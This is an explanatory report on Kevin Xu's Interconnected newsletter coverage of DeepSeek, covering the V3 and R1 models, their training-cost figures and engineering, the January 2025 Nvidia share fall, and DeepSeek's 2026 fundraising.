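# Kevin Xu's Interconnected on DeepSeek and the January 2025 market shock

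## Who writes Interconnected, and what did it publish about DeepSeek?

Kevin Xu, a technology investor who once worked in the Obama White House, writes Interconnected, a newsletter about technology, business, investing and US-China relations. On 3 January 2025 he published a post about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab then little known outside the field. On 27 January, alarm over the lab set off a steep fall in US technology shares. People in the industry now call the week around that date the "DeepSeek moment". Xu has since returned to the subject many times and changed parts of his argument.

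### The author and the fund

Xu describes a career in law, government, startups and software. Xu studied law and computer science at Stanford and international relations at Brown, and founded an e-commerce company and a health insurance startup. Xu also worked for the Department of Commerce and the White House. The White House job was in the press office, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from the days after the share fall. Other former employers include the database company PingCAP, the venture firm OSS Capital and GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, where Xu was a senior director for international expansion. This background shows in Xu's writing, which tends to treat DeepSeek more as an open-source project than as a Chinese company.

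Posts appear in English and Chinese, and occasionally in Japanese. Xu wants English and Chinese readers to have the same text, with no translator or news outlet in between. Paying members get extra posts and quarterly reviews of Xu's investments.

Those investments belong to Interconnected Capital, the hedge fund that Xu runs alongside the newsletter. In the annual letter for 2024, Xu describes it as "long-only", meaning that it buys shares and does not bet on their fall. It invests in the "picks and shovels" of the AI economy, the suppliers that earn money whichever AI companies succeed. A letter of April 2026 specifies both hardware and software suppliers. Such a fund does well while companies keep spending on AI infrastructure, and on 27 January 2025 shareholders doubted that this spending would continue. Xu's later view that the panic was largely a mistake therefore suits the fund, and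 it needs checking against the views of people with less at stake.

Xu is open about writing from an investor's perspective, and in *No Business Model* (January 2026) admits to wanting to own shares in DeepSeek. Xu's other interests are less obvious. For *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models?* (January 2025), Xu tried Chinese models on the servers of Nebius, a cloud company with data centers in Finland and France, and suggested Nebius to Western companies. Interconnected has since published six posts with Nebius in the title, including *Nebius: An Investor's Diary*.

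### V3, R1 and 27 January 2025

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese quant fund (one that trades using mathematical models and computers). On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a general language model of the kind that powers a chatbot. In *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages*, Xu (2025) compared V3 with two of the best US models of the day, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 equaled or beat them on a few major benchmarks. Specialists outside China pored over the release on Twitter through Christmas week, but Xu noticed much less discussion of it in China.

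R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3 and trained it further to reason, meaning that it writes out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI already sold a reasoning model, o1. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an overview written at Stanford soon after the share fall, Mok rated R1 equal to o1 in quality, 90 percent cheaper and nearly twice as fast. OpenAI's o1 Pro still gave better answers. In *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* (August 2025), Xu gives another reason for R1's popularity, that it was the first model to show users its whole chain of reasoning. OpenAI had held this back for fear that rivals would train their own models on it.

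Western markets hardly reacted for a week after the release. Then, on 27 January, Nvidia, which makes the chips most labs use to train their models, lost about 17 percent of its market value.

These comparisons date from the winter of 2024–25. DeepSeek released a successor, V4, in April 2026, and its technical report puts V4 three to six months behind the best closed models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged the gap to be larger.

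### How such models are made, run and shared

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Engineers train the model by passing enormous amounts of text through it while a program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question. A lab pays for a training run once, and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

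Both jobs run on graphics processors, or GPUs, and training effort is usually measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. Mok reports from DeepSeek's technical paper that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That is about 1,360 hours per chip, or roughly eight weeks of continuous work. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU hour to calculate a cost of $5.576 million, the source of the "$6 million" in the headlines. This figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

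The chips in that cluster were Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, in response to US export controls that have limited which advanced chips companies may sell to China since October 2022. Slower links matter in training because each of the thousands of chips computes part of a result and has to pass it to the others, and chips can sit idle while the data travels. A year after the controls began, the US banned the H800 for China as well. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was worse for training but still useful for inference.

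V3 also saved computation through its mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each piece. The computer still has to store the whole model, but it does the arithmetic only for the chosen part. V3 has 671 billion parameters. Its successor takes the design further. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the larger version at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3 percent, are active at a time.

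DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download their weights and run them. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the V4 Pro version DeepSeek issued in August 2026 as 893 gigabytes, far too large for a home computer. Claude and GPT-4o are closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or a licensed partner. Xu usually calls open-weight models "open source", a looser use of the term, and concedes in *No Business Model* that DeepSeek never released its training data or its main training code.

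Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop, and in January 2025 Xu ran a test that illustrates the difference between a model and the service built around it. He asked DeepSeek's model one question about political events in China in 1989 and one about Xi Jinping, in three settings. The copy on his laptop answered both, and DeepSeek's official website refused both. On Nebius, a European host, the model refused the first question and answered the second in the style of a state news agency. Xu concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud service. The Nebius result doesn't fit that conclusion well, because a European host has no obvious reason to add Chinese rules. The comparison is also weakened because the laptop ran the older V2. Xu called the test unsystematic from the start, and in the ChinaTalk interview he conceded that some of the censorship is in the model itself.

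### Did DeepSeek time R1 to upstage Trump?

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration, and within days the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers. In *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* (June 2025), Xu argues that DeepSeek was working to a different deadline, Chinese New Year, which was about a week later. Engineers in China want to release their work, watch it for a few days and then go home for a holiday that Xu compares to Christmas, Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July combined into two weeks. Xu counts the theory that DeepSeek chose the date to spoil the occasion in Washington among the "dumber hottakes" of the period. Xu also cites a story from Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said R1 so startled the company's AI team that its members canceled their travel, slept at the office and released a competing model on New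 Year's Eve, 28 January.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Xu assessed the theory as a former press officer. V3 came out the day after Christmas, about the worst time to seek attention in the West ("Your PR person should be fired immediately"). R1 came out on a day when Western reporters were focused on Trump, and its importance took a week to sink in. Xu thought Stargate did help DeepSeek, because a cheap model looked more striking beside a $500 billion plan. But the announcement surprised much of the AI world, and it is hard to see how a lab in Hangzhou could have planned around it.

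None of this evidence comes from inside DeepSeek. The Lunar New Year explains R1's release in January better than V3's in December, and by Xu's own account, specialists did notice V3 that Christmas week. Xu also dismisses a second rumor, that High-Flyer had bet on a fall in Nvidia's shares, as "conspiracy theory mumbo jumbo" without giving a reason. DeepSeek doesn't always release a model in time for the holiday. In January 2026 Xu reported high hopes for a new model before the New Year on 17 February, but V4 arrived in late April, after a failed training run and a difficult move toward Huawei's chips, according to Chinese press reports that ChinaTalk translated. Still, the New Year explanation for R1 assumes only that DeepSeek's engineers behave like those at other companies, and the inauguration theory has no comparable support.

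### The posts

Xu compiled six earlier posts in *"DeepSeek Moment" Anniversary in a Nashville Snowpocalypse* for the first anniversary of the fall in share prices. Xu expected three effects to last: open source as the default in advanced AI development, software specifications that guide the design of Chinese hardware, and research without a business model. The hardware theme comes from *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived* (August 2025).

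ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* reprints a long excerpt from the paid post of 3 January 2025, and the excerpt covers all three advantages. There is no such excerpt for the paid posts *DeepSeek Diffusion*, *The AI Competition as a Football Game* and *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, so the table describes them only from their public headings. The table's last two entries, *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* and *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, are about disputes in 2026.

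| Date | Post | Main point | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Jan 2025 | *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages* | DeepSeek's setup is unusual, so its success is a poor guide to other labs | Paid; opening free, long excerpt at ChinaTalk |
| 12 Jan 2025 | *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models?* | Censorship happens mainly in the hosted service | Free |
| 7 Feb 2025 | *DeepSeek Diffusion* | Subtitle: the contest is open against closed, and not just US against China | Paid; heading only |
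| 25 June 2025 | *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* | Expertise, data and academic habits favor open models in China | Free |
| 5 Aug 2025 | *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* | R1 pushed OpenAI to release an open-weight model | Free |
| 25 Aug 2025 | *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived* | A number format suited to Chinese chips matters more than the January panic | Free |
| 6 Jan 2026 | *The AI Competition as a Football Game* | Subtitle: a halftime score of USA 29, China 25 | Paid; heading only |
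| 16 Jan 2026 | *No Business Model* | Freedom from outside investors is DeepSeek's one lasting advantage | Free |
| 27 Jan 2026 | *"DeepSeek Moment" Anniversary* | A list of earlier posts, with three lasting themes | Free |
| 13 Apr 2026 | *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?* | Title only: DeepSeek's recruitment in Inner Mongolia | Paid; heading only |
| 16 June 2026 | *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* | Independent labs copy from US models because they lack good data | Free |
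| 19 June 2026 | *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* | A ban would hurt US startups and help Chinese models abroad | Free |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Xu, who visited all three before writing, thinks their common trait is independence. Unlike labs inside Alibaba or ByteDance, they can't draw on data from a parent company's other businesses. They also can't easily buy data, because China lacks specialist firms like those that pay programmers and consultants to produce training data for US labs. One team told Xu that it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. Xu therefore expects that cutting off distillation would set the independent labs back until a domestic data industry developed.

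The explanation is plausible, but it relies on which labs Anthropic caught distilling, and Xu grants that the big companies may distill too. It also reverses part of a June 2025 post that counted data among China's three structural advantages. A year later, Xu called the idea of a general data advantage a myth and kept the claim only for fields such as manufacturing.

Xu wrote the piece against a ban with Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose own newsletter has a similar name, Interconnects. They published it themselves after several media outlets turned it down. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Xu and Lambert feared that open models would be next. They argue that open models are the only counterweight to OpenAI and Anthropic, that many US startups depend on open models, including Chinese ones, and that US restrictions would push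 other countries toward Chinese models. They discuss safety only briefly, accepting that open models near the frontier need watching and relying on the programmers' maxim that many eyes find every bug. The maxim works less well for models than for source code, because people can't read billions of numerical weights the way they read code.

Up to 26 June 2026, the archive has no post with V4 or DeepSeek's fundraising in its title. The absence of the fundraising is more surprising, because *No Business Model* closes with the warning that if DeepSeek ever let in outside investors, what made it special "would be ruined for good". Five months later, DeepSeek took $7.4 billion in its first outside round, Yang, Liu and Osawa reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*. DeepSeek suspended a second round in July, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek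 said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

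## Why did Xu think DeepSeek was unlike other AI labs?

In his first post on DeepSeek, Xu mostly warned against drawing lessons from the lab. V3 had already started an argument about whether US export controls were working, and Xu wanted readers to notice first how odd DeepSeek was. It had grown out of a hedge fund, showed little interest in selling anything and ran its own machines.

### High-Flyer and its chips

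As Xu tells the story, Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University, struggled through several startups and then succeeded in quantitative trading, despite having no experience in it. His fund, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips to improve its trading, long before the export controls. Six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Liang spun DeepSeek out of the fund. Its stated mission was pure research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. This mission put off every venture capitalist he approached, so High-Flyer funded the lab.

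Most of Xu's account holds up. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) dates High-Flyer to 2015 and the large chip purchases to 2021, about a year before the first export controls. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves just as DeepSeek was starting, describes two supercomputers, one that cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs, and another that cost a billion yuan and held about 10,000 A100s. Liang also confirmed the trouble with investors, many of whom wanted products and a way to cash out sooner than a research lab could offer.

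Liang's account differs from Xu's on why High-Flyer bought the chips. He told Yu that trading alone would have needed "just a few cards" and that the firm bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. Liang had good reason to say this when he was launching a lab, but a business partner's memory supports his account. The partner, whom Ma quotes from the Financial Times, remembered Liang talking about a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models, and remembered not taking him seriously. DeepSeek was therefore less of a lucky by-product of trading than Xu suggests.

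The A100s also only partly explain V3, because DeepSeek trained it on the later H800s. Buying the A100s early helped the lab get started and gave it some practice running a large cluster.

### How two advantages led to a third

The first advantage Xu saw in DeepSeek was its lack of a business model. At most AI companies, the sales side wants chips to serve customers and researchers want the same chips for experiments. Xu thought this friction was inevitable at OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Moonshot and nearly every other lab. DeepSeek charged outside programmers to use its models, but in the ChinaTalk interview Xu guessed that the price barely covered costs and that the lab had no sales team. Anyone at DeepSeek with an idea about model design could test it with a training run.

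The second reason was that DeepSeek ran its own data center, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft, Anthropic on Amazon and the Chinese startup 01.ai on Alibaba. Xu concedes that renting frees researchers from looking after machines. But every cloud works a little differently, and a team that is short of chips gains from knowing how they are wired together. Liang gave Yu a more mundane reason for building a server room. High-Flyer had outgrown the commercial data center that housed its first few hundred chips.

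The second feature, running its own data center, is common among large companies such as Google and Meta. DeepSeek was rare because it had one without any pressure to earn money from it. However, Nathan Lambert, in the same issue of ChinaTalk that reprinted Xu's post, pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its GPUs.

Xu thought the first two advantages led to the third, skill at getting more out of limited hardware. Engineers who can try whatever they like, on machines they know thoroughly, get good at making those machines faster. Scarcity surely mattered as much as freedom. Xu writes that a "GPU poor" team has to get as much performance as possible from what it has. A lab with plenty of H100s could have had the same freedom and never tried to make them more efficient.

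In the interview, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, said DeepSeek had 150 engineers, about the size of OpenAI in 2020. He quoted a headhunter who said DeepSeek wanted people with three to five years of experience at most and passed over anyone with more than eight. Xu thought young engineers suited the work because they had no reputation to protect and would try ideas that might fail. They could also get chips almost immediately, whereas a researcher elsewhere might wait two weeks to test an idea.

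Liang had said much the same in a 2024 interview that Ma quotes. He said anyone with a good idea could use the training clusters at any time, although management allocated resources from the top once an idea showed promise. Much of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's culture comes from Liang's few interviews, and Xu remarked that they always have a recruiting element.

### The engineering in the V3 paper

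Xu drew his evidence for the third advantage from the infrastructure chapter of the V3 paper, his favorite part. He pointed to the training schedule, the number format and the handling of network traffic.

The network connecting DeepSeek's chips explains most of the rest of Xu's view. He reasoned that 2,048 H800s, at the usual eight per server, meant 256 servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that each server held eight. Chips exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second within a server, over Nvidia's NVLink, but at 50 gigabytes per second between servers, over another type of link called InfiniBand.

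V3 strains these links because it is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. For every token (a word or part of a word), the router picks eight experts, and the chip that holds the token has to send its data to the chips that hold those experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek's engineers found that this traffic took about as long as the computation itself. Without a fix, the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

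#### DualPipe

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages, gave each stage its own group of chips and passed small batches of text through the stages as on an assembly line. Each batch goes forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to calculate how to adjust the weights. Chips at the far end sit idle until the first batch reaches them, and engineers call these idle periods "bubbles".

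The DualPipe schedule sends batches in from both ends of the line at once, which shortens the wait. It also pairs the forward step of one batch with the backward step of another on the same chip, so the chip can compute for one batch while the other's data is in transit. In exchange, the system must hold two copies of the model's parameters.

In the paper's formulas, the idle time under 1F1B, a common older schedule, is (P − 1)(F + B), where P is the number of stages and F and B are the times for one forward and one backward step. Under DualPipe it is (P/2 − 1)(D + B − 3W), where D is the time for an overlapped pair of steps and W is the time for the part of the backward step that computes changes to the weights. For example, if a forward step takes one unit of time, a backward step two (one of them for W) and an overlapped pair three, the idle time with 16 stages falls from 45 units to 14.

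#### Traffic between the servers

DualPipe can hide the traffic only if the traffic is fast enough, so DeepSeek also wrote its own communication code. V3 sends each token to eight experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower InfiniBand link once per server, arriving at the chip in the same position as the one it left. NVLink then carries it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Since NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, it can deliver the token to an average of 3.2 experts per server in the time InfiniBand needs for one delivery. At that rate, V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token across four servers with the same communication time.

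This is the paper's best support for Xu's argument. The four-server limit is a rule about how the model selects its experts, and DeepSeek's engineers say they designed the communication code together with the routing method and the layout of their cluster. A team that thought about the model and the machines separately would probably not have come up with the limit.

The communication code also includes the work "below CUDA" that impressed many commentators. CUDA is the software platform programmers normally use to write code for Nvidia's chips. PTX, a more detailed instruction language, sits beneath it and is close to the chip's own machine code. The V3 paper describes this work in a short passage, though Xu placed it in the R1 paper in the ChinaTalk interview. DeepSeek used custom PTX instructions so that the code moving data would interfere less with the code doing the arithmetic. This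 is impressive engineering, but DeepSeek was still using Nvidia's software.

#### FP8

Labs had usually trained models with numbers stored in 16 or 32 bits. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication in FP8, an eight-bit format that takes half the memory of a 16-bit one and in theory doubles the speed. Xu compares the change to keeping fewer decimal places. The comparison is correct but leaves out the format's limited range, which also causes trouble. Software has to scale each set of numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single extremely large value then pushes the rest toward zero.

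DeepSeek dealt with this by scaling the numbers in small groups. It scaled activations, the model's intermediate results, in groups of 128 and weights in blocks of 128 by 128, so that an outlier could affect only its own group. (UE8M0, which Xu wrote about in a later post, is a format for these scaling factors.) The engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so they moved the running total into 32-bit storage every 128 elements. They kept the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, such as attention and token routing, in higher precision.

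DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with a 16-bit format. In its paper, DeepSeek calls V3 the first demonstration of FP8 training on an extremely large model.

### Was DeepSeek really an exception?

Xu concluded that DeepSeek's achievement "may be hard to replicate elsewhere". He likened the lab to a university group with a large budget, plenty of computing power and no grant applications to write. In the interview, he told listeners to pause before seeing a larger pattern in DeepSeek.

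By January 2026, as Xu acknowledged in *No Business Model*, Alibaba and others had followed with strong open-weight models, and DeepSeek's were no longer the most capable, the cheapest or the most open. If Alibaba, a huge commercial company with sales targets and internal politics, could produce comparable models, a lab didn't need DeepSeek's peculiar set-up to do so.

In Xu's defense, later labs could read the V3 paper, and copying a method is easier than inventing it. DeepSeek's set-up may have helped it develop the method first. But readers in January 2025 mainly wanted to know whether they could learn anything from V3 about Chinese AI in general. Xu's warning was too cautious on that point, because V3 was an early sign of what several Chinese labs could do.

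### The case for having no business model

Once the lead in models was gone, Xu's case rested on the first of the three advantages. *No Business Model* calls it DeepSeek's only enduring one because it keeps everyone in the lab working toward the same end. Nobody fights over chips, because none are needed for products, and without an outside valuation there is less envy and self-importance over paper wealth. Even Elon Musk's lab xAI, which Xu had previously compared with DeepSeek, had just raised $20 billion.

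Xu considered whether voting rules could protect a lab that took investors' money. At Thinking Machines Lab, a US startup, the founder has one more vote than the rest of the board combined. Xu thought this made little difference in the long run, because venture investors expect a large commercial return however the board votes.

The post gives no example of research that DeepSeek could do and a commercial lab couldn't, so the advantage is hard to test. Xu's account of the money is also doubtful. He writes that High-Flyer made more than $700 million in profit in 2025 on a 53 percent return. Other press reports estimate that the fund earned about that much in fees, before salaries and other costs. This is more plausible, because if $700 million were the whole gain from a 53 percent return, High-Flyer would have been managing only about $1.3 billion, less than a tenth of the 100 billion yuan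 it had reached in 2021.

Xu also doubted that DeepSeek needed much more computing power. He cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had said that good research needs some computing power but not necessarily the largest amount. In 2023, however, Liang had told 于 that researchers' "thirst for compute is never-ending".

### The investors arrive

In April 2026, three months after the post, DeepSeek opened talks with investors. Press reports first put the round at $300 million or more, at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By June the round had grown to about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and the valuation had passed $50 billion. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that a Chinese luggage maker with a small indirect stake had confirmed both sums in a stock-exchange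 filing.

Under the round's unusual terms, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no chance to sell for five years. Only China's state AI fund invested directly and kept its votes. Its stake was small, about 980 million yuan according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, twice as much as Tencent and four times as much as the battery maker CATL. That was only about 40 percent of the round, not a controlling share, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* calls it. Liang's control rests more on the other investors' lack of votes.

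The Information attributes the change of heart to alarm at Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Later reports stress computing power and staff. 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), a market report from September, lists the main uses for the new money as data centers, model development, and hiring and retaining researchers. ByteDance and Xiaomi had lured away some of DeepSeek's researchers. DeepSeek then had about 300 employees and planned to hire 150 more, so the small lab discussed in Xu's interview was already becoming a medium-sized company.

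In the days after the January 2025 crash, Xu gave DeepSeek a good chance of keeping its structure for "at least another year or two", and the structure lasted about sixteen months. He was less accurate about why it would change. He expected DeepSeek to take outside money if Washington loosened the export controls and the company suddenly needed cash for Nvidia chips, but the reported motives had more to do with rivals.

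The second round went ahead after its pause in July, which Fan and Li attribute partly to Liang's frustration that his remarks to investors had circulated online. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found the new shareholders in official company records in November. Their investment vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, which is now valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the amount raised, but press reports put it at 105.5 billion yuan, which would be 17.1 percent of that valuation, close to the vehicle's stake. The 31 investors include the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, and 郑 reports that they have no votes either.

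Outsiders can see no sign so far that the money has ruined DeepSeek, as Xu predicted it would. Liang told investors that research would come before short-term profit and that the models would stay open, and the August version of V4 Pro, two months after the first round closed, was still open-weight. The investors can't outvote him, and those in the first round can't leave before 2031. The commercial side is growing, however. The Information put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times the total for 2025. That is less than 1 percent of what DeepSeek raised in June, and the company made a loss.

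A stock-market listing would be a harder test of Xu's prediction, because DeepSeek would have public shareholders and make regular disclosures. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai and planned to appoint Yan Wentao, a venture investor, as its first finance chief.

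Xu had argued that valuations and stock options breed envy and poaching. But 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026) reports that Liang wants the proceeds of the listing partly to offer core researchers more attractive share awards, because richer companies keep poaching them. Xu also knew that DeepSeek was losing people without such incentives. *No Business Model* mentions Luo Fuli, a star researcher who had left to lead Xiaomi's AI work.

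## What did the $6 million training figure mean, and was the market right to panic?

The $5.576 million figure that frightened investors comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek's engineers counted 2.664 million H800 hours for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They added 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They then multiplied the total by an assumed price of $2 an hour. The pre-training count matches the report's rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, applied to V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens.

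### What the sum leaves out

The $6 million covers chip time for the final training run. It excludes salaries, data and failed ideas. It also excludes the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

Nathan Lambert estimated the rest in an analysis that ChinaTalk excerpted alongside Xu's post. Labs usually test their ideas on thousands of small models before committing to a large one. Lambert guessed that these experiments took two to four times the computing reported for V3, which would be $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's rate. He put electricity for a cluster of more than 10,000 chips at over $10 million a year, and thought a technical team of 139, the number of authors on the V3 paper, could easily cost that much too. Buying the chips would probably cost more than $1 billion, at $30,000 for an H100. Lambert concluded that DeepSeek's yearly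 costs were closer to $500 million, or even $1 billion, than to $5.5 million.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reached similar figures in *DeepSeek Debates* four days after the shares fell. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and they estimated its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, with $944 million in operating costs. They believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. That is about 24 times the number in V3's cluster.

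These are outsiders' estimates, and Lambert's depends on how much of the hardware DeepSeek paid for itself. But they don't contradict the $5.6 million, which is what it would cost someone who already knew what to do to repeat the last step. Lambert and SemiAnalysis were estimating the cost of a lab that could work out what to do. Many headlines compared the cost of DeepSeek's last step with the entire budgets of US companies, which made the gap look enormous. A fairer comparison is with the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Patel and colleagues put in the tens of millions of dollars. V3 was still cheaper, but by a much smaller factor.

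### Why Llama cost eleven times as much

In his 3 January post, Xu made a fairer comparison than most. He set V3 beside Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, and put Meta's training cost at 11 times DeepSeek's. Both figures are for a final training run.

Most of the gap comes from the design of the two models. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, according to a common rule of thumb that *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses. The rule counts only the parameters active for each token in a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, but all the parameters in a dense model such as Llama.

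| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |

The estimate for Llama agrees with the total that Meta's Llama Team published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so the number of active parameters explains almost all of the difference in arithmetic. If V3 had been dense, using all 671 billion parameters for every token, it would have needed about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as Llama.

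In the excerpt of his post that ChinaTalk reprinted, Xu doesn't mention this and credits V3's low cost to DeepSeek's engineering. Ritwik Gupta, a Berkeley researcher writing in the same issue, put mixture of experts first in his list of causes. If Llama took 11.5 times as much arithmetic as V3 and cost 11 times as much, DeepSeek and Meta paid about the same for each calculation. DeepSeek's engineering seems to have brought its restricted chips level with Meta's, which is a significant achievement, but it didn't produce an elevenfold saving.

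The engineering did make the design practical. Without it, delays in moving data might have doubled the cost of the run, though even then the run would have cost less than a fifth as much as Llama's.

Meta knew about mixture of experts, but its Llama Team chose a dense model instead to make training as stable as possible, since a large run can go wrong midway and waste weeks of work. DeepSeek used mixture of experts despite that risk, and its engineers report that they never had to roll back V3's training. Investors could therefore have read V3 as evidence that a known technique worked at large scale, which is less alarming than a secret Chinese method for making computation cheap.

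### From a good "cost profile" to a misleading claim

On 3 January 2025 Xu reported the training cost plainly and praised V3's "extremely good cost profile". In the ChinaTalk interview, after the share fall, he called the figure "cherry-picked". In August he called it misleading, after OpenAI released its open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss, and said the larger version took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. In his Interconnected post on the release, Xu joked that OpenAI and DeepSeek were alike even in how they misled people, because both had left out everything they spent before the final run.

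Calling the figure "misleading" is a little unfair to DeepSeek, whose engineers listed the exclusions in the sentence after the total. But they did choose to convert GPU hours into dollars at an assumed rental price, and readers repeated the dollar figure without the exclusions.

Xu's August post also mistakenly gives 2.66 million H800 hours as the time DeepSeek needed to train R1. Those are V3's pre-training hours. R1 started from V3's finished base model, so its own training was far shorter. DeepSeek hadn't published a figure for R1 when Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025, and they suspected the company was hiding how many chips it had. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 more to train R1. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is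 about 147,000 GPU hours, or just under $295,000 at $2 an hour, roughly 5 percent of V3's training cost.

This figure has the same limits as V3's. DeepSeek's researchers first tried the method on a smaller model using A100s, and the total excludes that work. Still, the figure weakens SemiAnalysis's suspicion, because 512 chips is a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described.

### What investors sold on 27 January

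Nvidia's 17 percent fall erased nearly $600 billion of its market value, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* (2026). Xu puts the loss across the stock market at $1 trillion. Investors reasoned that if a good model cost $6 million, the big technology companies were buying far too many chips. But shares in cloud software companies held up, since cheap models might help firms that build applications. Shares in Alibaba, which many investors treat as a stand-in for Chinese AI, rose quickly and then fell back.

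Cheaper training reduces demand for chips only if labs want to train the same models as before. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, while labs kept spending more because they used the savings to build better models. On that view, V3 was roughly on trend. It matched GPT-4o, which was already more than seven months old. Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. SemiAnalysis was already seeing higher rental prices for H100s, whereas a glut of chips would have lowered them.

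#### Xu's letter to investors

Xu's first verdict was less confident than his later one. In the annual letter of 2 February 2025, he worried that US shares were so expensive that the smallest disappointment could hurt them, and gave DeepSeek's arrival as a good example. He mocked the Stargate announcement, saying it had been "pricked" by a Hangzhou lab unknown to most people, "though not to me". He didn't call the sell-off a mistake.

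On 1 January 2025 the fund held Nebius, Elastic, GitLab, Kingsoft Cloud, Twilio, Hut 8 and Entergy, but not Nvidia. Xu describes the portfolio as mostly cloud software, the part of the market that held up on 27 January. He says the portfolio had more than recovered its fourth-quarter losses in the first weeks of the year. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, was more exposed to doubts about AI spending.

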